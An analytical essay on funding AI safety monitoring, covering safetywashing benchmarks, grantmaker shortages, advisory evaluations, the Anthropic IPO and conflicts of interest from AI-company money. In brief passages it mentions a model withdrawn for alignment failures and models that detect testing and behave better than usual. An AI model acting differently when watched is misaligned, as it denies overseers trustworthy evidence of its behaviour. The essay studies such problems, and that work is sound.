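Around half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked general ability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as an advance in honesty. Researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation, which Ren and colleagues list as one cause of safetywashing. A laboratory that wants to improve mathematical reasoning can describe the work as learning to supervise superhuman systems, and so attract funders who would not pay for a mathematics project.

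The correlations don't show that work on these subjects is useless. If a new training method raised one model's TruthfulQA score from 50% to 70% without changing its performance in mathematics, that would be progress on truthfulness, even though bigger models usually score higher too. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely keep such comparisons fair once a test becomes popular. For example, researchers studying image recognition in poor conditions adjusted scores for general ability in early work but later stopped.

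The study also has limits. It tested language models from 2024 or earlier, and new training methods can change the correlations, so Ren and colleagues recommend remeasuring them regularly. They left out fields without established tests, including the study of what happens inside a model. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the weapons test, one of the tests that came out well. But the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had led the creation of ETHICS, which came out badly.

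Funders of hazard monitoring may want a test whose results are strongly linked to capability. More capable models score worse on the weapons test because they know more that an attacker could use, and a test that failed to detect this would be faulty. The charge of relabelling therefore applies mainly to companies that report rising scores as proof of safety, and to research grants that fund ordinary improvements.

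The objection that monitoring could speed up AI development is harder to answer. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as an implicit competition between developers, so a public test of what agents can do gives every company a score to beat. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private or reporting only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but this makes their work harder for outsiders to check.

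### More money than the field can use

In spring 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that "nobody seems to have a concrete idea" of how to use hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI go well. He offered prizes for short essays on this and three other questions.

In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026, and thinks the field might soon receive that much every year. Stan puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, though this depends on two stock market listings. That would be about $36 million a year for each of the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

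One objection is that there may be too few grantmakers to allocate more money well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they handled $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. At $5 billion, each would be responsible for $83 million to $167 million. Judging hundreds of young organisations well takes time, and Hazell thinks funders already miss good grants because they have too few staff. According to a recruitment notice in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other funders, some of whom could give billions.

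These accounts come from people with an interest in hiring more grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours is funded largely by grants. The accounts also conflict with an older explanation for the lack of spending. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, admitted that it had too few technical staff. But he reported that when they looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

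The shortage of worthy applicants seems to have eased. Mowshowitz struggled to find them for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 but found an abundance in 2024. In 2025 there were even more, and many were growing beyond what the fund could support. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman planned to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians for his new safety institute by January 2027 and as many as 100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451* (2026). Few of these mathematicians would have been included in any earlier count of safety researchers.

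Funders can also pay to remove the shortage. Hazell describes grantmakers who recruit founders and design new programmes, and Coefficient Giving built Project Tailwind for this purpose. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement from April 2026, proposes letting anyone review grants in public, so that people with good judgment can build a track record and later direct money themselves. These efforts all take longer than making a grant, and a new grantmaker won't know within her first year whether her first choices were good.

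*The Flood*, an essay on American AI politics, warns against overspending on a few groups. It says that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington could use a sudden increase in donations, and that visible spending by so few could make opponents more determined. It recommends building a wider range of organisations first. A monitoring group that grew tenfold in a year would face a similar but less political problem, since it would need to train and supervise its new evaluators while still doing reliable work.

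Another risk is that the funding stops. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked roughly five people with relevant experience how likely AI companies were to lose most of their value, for example 80%, within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. If AI companies did lose that much value, organisations that had hired in the expectation of money from AI shares would have to cut staff. Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, because safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled.

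The shortage of people makes it doubtful that the field could use $40 billion next year, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse another $1 billion. The shortage also affects some kinds of monitoring more than others. METR needs people who could work at an AI company, while an incident database mostly needs careful editors, who should be easier to find because newspapers have been laying them off for years.

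### Findings that nobody has to act on

Evaluators' findings are often advisory, so companies are free to ignore them. The White House accord doesn't change this, because it is only "morally binding", as quoted in *AI #188* (2026).

Developers sometimes act on bad test results without a legal order. In autumn 2026, according to *AI #188*, OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so this is good evidence that test results can influence developers. But OpenAI had found the failures itself and decided alone how to respond. By early December GPT-6.2 Astra was in use, according to *AI #197* (2026), and users had no independent ruling on whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier model's failures.

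Monitoring can also lead lawmakers to grant the powers it lacks. After the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, lawmakers who had ignored the subject began asking for meetings. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, arranged to see one member of Congress and ended up with about six in the room. By December, California's governor was considering a special session of the legislature on AI. Nobody can say how much of this came from published investigations rather than the resignation, but lawmakers are unlikely to write rules about dangers that no one has documented.

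Founders Pledge reverses the objection, arguing that governments already have authority to test some models, but their small teams can't yet test for the right risks or compare results between companies. Legal duties without that ability would give "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". On this view, a country that waits for strong laws before paying for monitoring will pass laws that nobody can enforce. The argument is sound but limited, because it would apply equally to a country that funded tests for ten years and never passed the laws.

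Even if every finding had consequences, a test might not predict what a model does in use. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By the usual statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar requests. If people make 100,000 such requests a day, it could still comply with about 300 of them.

Even that calculation assumes the test resembles real use. Attackers invent requests that evaluators haven't thought of, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than usual. Some tests measure something other than real use. The weapons test in the safetywashing study, for example, measures knowledge, and a model that scores well may still be little help to someone trying to grow a virus in a laboratory.

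This objection is strong against treating a passed test as a certificate of safety, but weaker against monitoring in general, because incident records and logs of live systems are direct evidence of what models do in use. Evaluators can also use them to find which of their tests failed to predict problems. A funder who takes the objection seriously should therefore move some money from testing before release to monitoring afterwards, and may need to spend more overall.

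### The price of delay and the price of a life

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He meant that slower progress would postpone medicines and other inventions. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI eventually prevented one in ten of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 300,000 more deaths.

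Jones favours much higher spending on safety, but he made a more careful version of this argument in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He argues that people who are already comfortable gain less and less from extra income, so they shouldn't risk extinction just to become richer. But they should accept considerably more risk if AI would also help them live longer, because lives are then at stake either way.

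A supporter of delay can use the same arithmetic. With 340 million Americans, a year's delay that causes 300,000 deaths is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.09 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Whether to delay therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help, and monitoring is one way to find out.

Monitoring alone rarely slows anything. It leads to a long delay only if someone acts on a bad result, and a good result can prevent such a delay.

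But critics are right that some supporters of monitoring want to slow AI down. *Open Thread 462* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, welcomes the California governor's plans and expresses the most enthusiasm for a cap on the speed of automated AI research, which the plans mention only as a vague possibility. Opponents of such a cap may reasonably suspect that money for monitoring will help bring it about.

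Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gives a different reason to spend less. According to *AI #188*, he regards safety as an engineering problem and expects the AI companies to solve it, though he favours much stricter treatment if they can't. Nvidia profits from rapid growth in AI, but his position is coherent, and it requires somebody to check whether the companies have succeeded.

The money could also do more good elsewhere. GiveWell's estimates suggest that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $2 billion would save 400,000 people, most of them young children. To save as many in expectation, $2 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the chance that all 8 billion people die by 1 in 20,000. That is a much harder test than the 1 in 1.7 million that is enough at the value American regulators place on a life.

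If malaria charities received $2 billion at once, the cost of saving each life would rise, and a British minister who cuts AISI's budget is unlikely to send the savings to Africa. But some donors do choose between global health and AI safety. Good Ventures funds both, and Coefficient expected it to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, about a tenth of the assets it held in 2025.

Whether that was a mistake depends mostly on how large the risk is. To justify the spending, a donor who puts the risk of extinction at 1% needs to believe that $2 billion would eliminate one two-hundredth of that risk, which a few successful projects might plausibly achieve. If the donor puts the risk at 0.01%, the same money would have to eliminate half of it, and the donor should probably spend it on mosquito nets instead.

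## Does dependence on AI companies and AI wealth affect the work?

Researchers have found many financial ties between AI companies and the academics who study AI's harms, but little direct evidence that those ties change the academics' conclusions. A funder can also shape a field by paying for research on some questions and not others, even if every resulting paper is correct.

The tobacco industry influenced both what researchers concluded and what they studied. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco, compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Lawyers usually chose the projects at the industry's own research council, which refused proposals that described smoking as dangerous and steered money towards the basic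 science of cancer (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020, *The Grey Hoodie Project*). Much of that science was sound, but it didn't threaten cigarette sales.

### Company money in universities

Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, of Harvard Medical School, asked whether technology companies could influence AI ethics in similar ways. They listed the 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded whether any of these companies had ever employed a professor or paid for their graduate study. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

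| Professors | Number | Had direct company funding | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who didn't publish enough information to classify. The share with direct funding would be 39% if none of the 16 unclassified ethics authors had taken company money, and 71% if all of them had.

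Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this funding gives companies a way to influence what ethicists work on. But the share of professors with such funding is 58% both in AI ethics and in AI as a whole, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethics and may simply have been paying for AI research in general. Even so, a professor who relies on Google to fund her computer vision work could hesitate before criticising Google in an ethics paper.

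"Any financial tie" is a loose measure, because an internship twenty years ago counts the same as a large current grant. The same problem affects the study's result that 10 of the 17 position papers it found on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author who had received money from these companies at some point.

The study shows how common the ties were, but it didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Barnes and Bero made that comparison for research on smoking. To do the same for AI, a researcher could collect 100 papers on whether a company's hiring software is fair, have readers who don't know the funding classify the conclusions, and then compare the funded papers with the unfunded ones.

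Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the four universities are richer and better connected than most. They also list weaknesses in the tobacco comparison. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy than that cigarettes kill smokers. Academics often need a company's permission to examine its systems. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release the documents that revealed their intentions. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies set out to manipulate academics.

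They chose the comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because early readers couldn't see how funding might sway research. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, later called the paper divisive in an interview with Williams (2021), *The paper has been very divisive*. His own funding shows how hard industry ties are to avoid. He disclosed that some of it came from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

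The study's clearest example of interference occurred inside Google. Reuters reported in 2020 that the company had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about papers on some subjects. These instructions affected Google's employees and probably academics who wrote papers with them, but they don't show that Google treats the universities it funds the same way.

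*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers and that the top AI conferences engage with them more than with unfunded work. Company money may have brought these papers attention, or companies may have picked researchers whom others would have cited anyway. The study covers AI research as a whole, so the pattern could be different in ethics and safety.

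*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, pays for student fellowships because universities have ethics boards to oversee experiments on people. Another wanted companies to do their riskier research in a more academic way. A third suspected that some people in AI safety are prejudiced against universities. If so, sending more money through universities would require persuading funders as well as protecting academics. These interviews give a few people's impressions and do not measure influence.

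### Munich and Amazon

The terms of a gift can show how much power a company has, even if it never uses that power. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on AI ethics. The university stressed that the institute would be independent. Later that year the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Facebook would pay in yearly instalments, which it could stop without giving a reason. The newspaper also reported that the university needed Facebook's consent to replace the institute's director, the philosopher Christoph Lütge.

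With equal instalments of $1.5 million, an institute that published a damaging study of Facebook's news feed after two years would still have had $4.5 million to lose. Nothing in the reporting suggested that Facebook had threatened anyone, but even without a threat, a cautious director could see the advantage of studying self-driving cars instead.

Amazon had less control over its money in the fairness programme it shared with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF chose projects through its usual peer review, and Amazon had no vote, so a team could win a grant to study the faults of Amazon's products. Amazon couldn't cancel a grant because of an unwelcome finding and could only respond by declining to fund another programme.

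The timing still looked bad because two months before the announcement, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had published an audit in which Amazon's face-analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time. Amazon disputed their methods. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Nature* that the NSF was lending Amazon its reputation for a sum that hardly mattered to the company. He thought this made public research less able to counterbalance industry-funded research.

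Peer review also couldn't protect a subject that the programme left out. A project to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone fits more easily into a programme on fairness than a project to argue that the police shouldn't use it at all. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that computer scientists often reduce fairness to a mathematical problem, which suits companies that sell technical solutions. But many computer scientists would choose mathematical problems without Amazon's encouragement.

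### Do a few donors narrow the research?

In AI safety, critics worry more about a small group of private donors than about company grants. Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other donors that researchers have good reason to learn what its staff like to fund. Suppose a young researcher wants to study how investors press AI companies to release models early. If she thinks Coefficient would prefer another study of deceptive models, she may propose that instead, and the project she dropped won't appear in any database.

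The choice of evaluators can change who gets money, as it did for MIRI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. When one funder dominates a field, it alone judges most large grants.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches" and that he didn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation should help, but perhaps less than its size suggests. Berger says in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the two funders have chosen many of the same areas, and the foundation hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on disease.

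### The complaint from PauseAI

Critics also accuse donors of favouring groups that AI companies are comfortable with. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reports that she has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, along with Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new AI wealth. Coefficient therefore has a financial reason not to annoy future donors who work at Anthropic.

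Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. But the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

These ties don't prove Elmore's charge. Coefficient might think that protests achieve little or put off politicians who would otherwise help. Outsiders could judge better if it published how its staff assessed PauseAI and similar campaigns. Coefficient's support for Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, doesn't disprove the charge either, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival.

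Tallinn is a better counterexample to the idea that investors in AI companies won't fund those companies' critics. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet he also funds MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

A list of grants can't show whether a grantmaker acted from shared beliefs or self-interest, because both could produce the same pattern. Karnofsky has argued for finding ways to help companies reduce risk without slowing down. A grantmaker who agreed with him would choose technical research over protests, and so would one who wanted to protect the value of Anthropic's shares.

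### Congressional fellows

The accusation of buying political influence became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing lawmakers' attention away from present harms and towards the risk of human extinction. They also feared that the fellows would promote licensing rules that favoured leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

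Horizon replied that it selected the fellows itself and didn't tell them which policies to support. Open Philanthropy said it had no part in placing them. Other organisations have paid for congressional fellows for decades, partly because offices in Congress can't afford many experts.

The reporting showed that a donor interested in catastrophic risk was helping to pay people who advised lawmakers about AI. It didn't identify a vote or a clause in a bill that would have been different without them, but some influence is likely. If a senator's office has two people covering all of technology and gets a third for free, that person will write some of the briefings the senator reads, even if the donor gives no instructions.

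Berger accepts that philanthropy often supports causes most voters wouldn't choose, and thinks this is one of its proper uses. Coefficient, for example, funded AI safety when most people thought the subject strange, and it funds work on shrimp welfare. His argument is stronger for research than for advice to Congress, because research has little effect unless it persuades someone, while a new rule binds people who never agreed to it. The question of democracy came up in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who has long argued that large foundations exercise power without being accountable to the public. If Washington's AI experts come to depend on donations of AI shares, his concern will apply to far larger sums than those in the 2023 report.

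### When donors' wealth depends on AI companies

If an evaluator finds something alarming, investors could lose confidence in AI companies, and a donor whose fortune is in AI shares would lose money. The evaluator's next grant may then be smaller, even if the donor never complains. Stan calls independent scrutiny of advanced AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning that its budget rises and falls with their share prices.

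Anthropic's rules don't clearly cover reviewers funded by its employees' donations. Its updated safety policy, which Karnofsky helped to write, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. A nonprofit that depends on those donations owns no shares, yet it would suffer if the share price fell. METR avoids the problem by refusing money from employees of frontier AI companies, but a smaller group might not be able to do without that money.

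Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. At 5%, roughly what American law requires of private foundations, they would give $18.5 billion. Both figures cover giving to all causes. If a twentieth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be about $1.9 billion, close to the high estimate of all donor and government funding in 2026.

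The projection assumed that both companies would list their shares. Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $93.5 billion, including money from extra shares bought by the banks that ran the sale. But OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Much of the money in the projection is therefore still in shares of a private company.

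Anthropic's shares rose and fell sharply in their first four days of trading. The table shows how that changed the value of the nearly 850 million shares in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and of the founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares. KSL values the founders' promise at $112 billion at the offer price, and the other values are scaled from that figure. The number of shares in the fund comes from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, and the closing price on November 24 comes from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

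| Share price | When | Founders' pledges | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | Offer price | $112 billion | $71 billion |
| $111.50 | First trade, November 19 | $150 billion | $95 billion |
| $97.17 | Close, November 19 | $131 billion | $83 billion |
| $81.91 | Close, November 24 | $111 billion | $70 billion |
| $16.60 | If the price fell 80% from the offer | $22 billion | $14 billion |

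Between the first trade and the close on November 24, the founders' pledges lost about $40 billion in value, roughly twenty times the high estimate of safety funding for 2026. But even after an 80% fall, the pledges would be worth $22 billion, so a crash wouldn't necessarily leave the field poorer than it is now. It would most hurt organisations that had already hired people based on the higher price.

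The early fall in Anthropic's share price is also a poor guide to the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points out that Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012. Facebook later made Moskovitz rich enough to become the largest donor to AI safety.

Most of the money is still in Anthropic shares that can't be sold yet. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to 365, although other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders also have exceptions, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks a day after the debut.

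A nonprofit that hires staff in December because an employee has promised it 10,000 shares is taking a risk. The shares were worth $1.1 million at the first trade and about $820,000 on November 24, and nobody knows what they will be worth in May. The employee could also change her mind. Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each one donated by newer staff, so the charity could lose up to four times her own gift.

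Grantmakers have discussed whether AI companies might lose most of their value within two years, and many charities remember the FTX collapse. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders gives less protection when they own shares in the same few companies. A crash could cut gifts from Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation all at once, and the companies could lay off safety staff too. Hospitals and banks would keep using the AI models they had already bought, and those models would still need testing.

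Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that came from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, so the couple still provided roughly four-fifths. Finding new donors would make Coefficient less dependent on the couple, but many of the richest new donors work at Anthropic.

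### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a full list of funders, because missing information was the biggest obstacle to their study. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but they seem to differ over whether to declare past grants, special access to data and joint projects with companies. The 2025 paper suggests that journals audit old papers and punish concealment, if necessary by retraction. It also calls for journalists to ask about industry money whenever they interview a scientist about technology.

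Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and that Longview had given money to its publisher. The disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias, but they still can't know how a reporter with other funders would have covered the story.

Abdalla and Abdalla go further and want ethics research to be separate from computer science departments and free of company money. Engineers could still take company grants for technical problems. This could work for a philosopher who needs only a library, but it would do less for someone studying an unreleased model, who would need the company's permission even without taking its money.

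Recusal means that a grantmaker with a personal interest in an application leaves the decision to others. It works well when there are plenty of others, but Hazell estimates that only a few dozen people make AI safety grants. Suppose four of them understand a proposal well enough to judge it. If two used to work with the applicant and a third lives with her, one person is left to decide. Recusal also can't help if the whole organisation hopes for donations from the company under study.

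Grant funds haven't always had formal rules on conflicts of interest. In an undated forum exchange, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one manager expected to have a more formal policy by the next round. Another participant noticed that most of the independent researchers who had recently won AI safety grants had little or no presence online, which would make it hard for outsiders to check for personal connections.

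Blind selection can hide applicants' names from reviewers. That would reduce favouritism, but in a field this small a reviewer may recognise a proposal from its ideas. Hiding names also works better for a mathematical proof, which a reviewer can judge without knowing who wrote it, than for a $5 million grant to a new organisation, where the funder needs to know who will run it. It is more practical to keep donors out of the selection, as the NSF did with Amazon and Britain's AI Security Institute does in the Alignment Project.

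An endowment offers stronger protection, because nobody has to ask the donor for more, but it is expensive. At a spending rate of 4% a year, an evaluator with annual costs of $10 million would need $250 million. The evaluator should also sell any AI shares in the endowment quickly. If a donor had endowed it with $250 million of Anthropic stock at the first trade, and it had kept all of the stock, the endowment would have been worth about $184 million by November 24, enough for about $7.3 million a year. If the evaluator had instead sold the shares at once and bought a broad mix of investments, its income would have depended much less on the company it was testing.

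An endowment can also keep an organisation running for decades after its work has stopped being useful, because the organisation no longer needs to persuade anyone to fund it. Stanford's century-long AI study limits this risk by recruiting new experts every five years, but a permanent team of evaluators would need some other form of review. A donor could instead promise ten years of funding in cash, which would outlast most stock market slumps without supporting the organisation for ever.

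A pooled fund makes it harder for one donor to punish a grantee. If ten donors contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the fund loses a tenth of its money, and its managers can spread the loss over many grants. But pooling doesn't protect against a crash in AI share prices if all ten donors hold shares in AI companies. To guard against both problems, a fund could look for donors whose money comes from other industries, such as shipping or supermarkets, and ask those with AI shares to give cash early.

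Public money depends least on AI companies' share prices, although a severe crash would also reduce tax revenue. Its recipients depend on politics instead, as the American testing centre CAISI and researchers with NSF grants have found. Since governments and AI donors are unlikely to object to the same findings, an evaluator funded by both is safer than one that relies entirely on either. METR gets some of that protection from its mix of gifts, grants and public contracts, but most smaller groups have no comparable mix.
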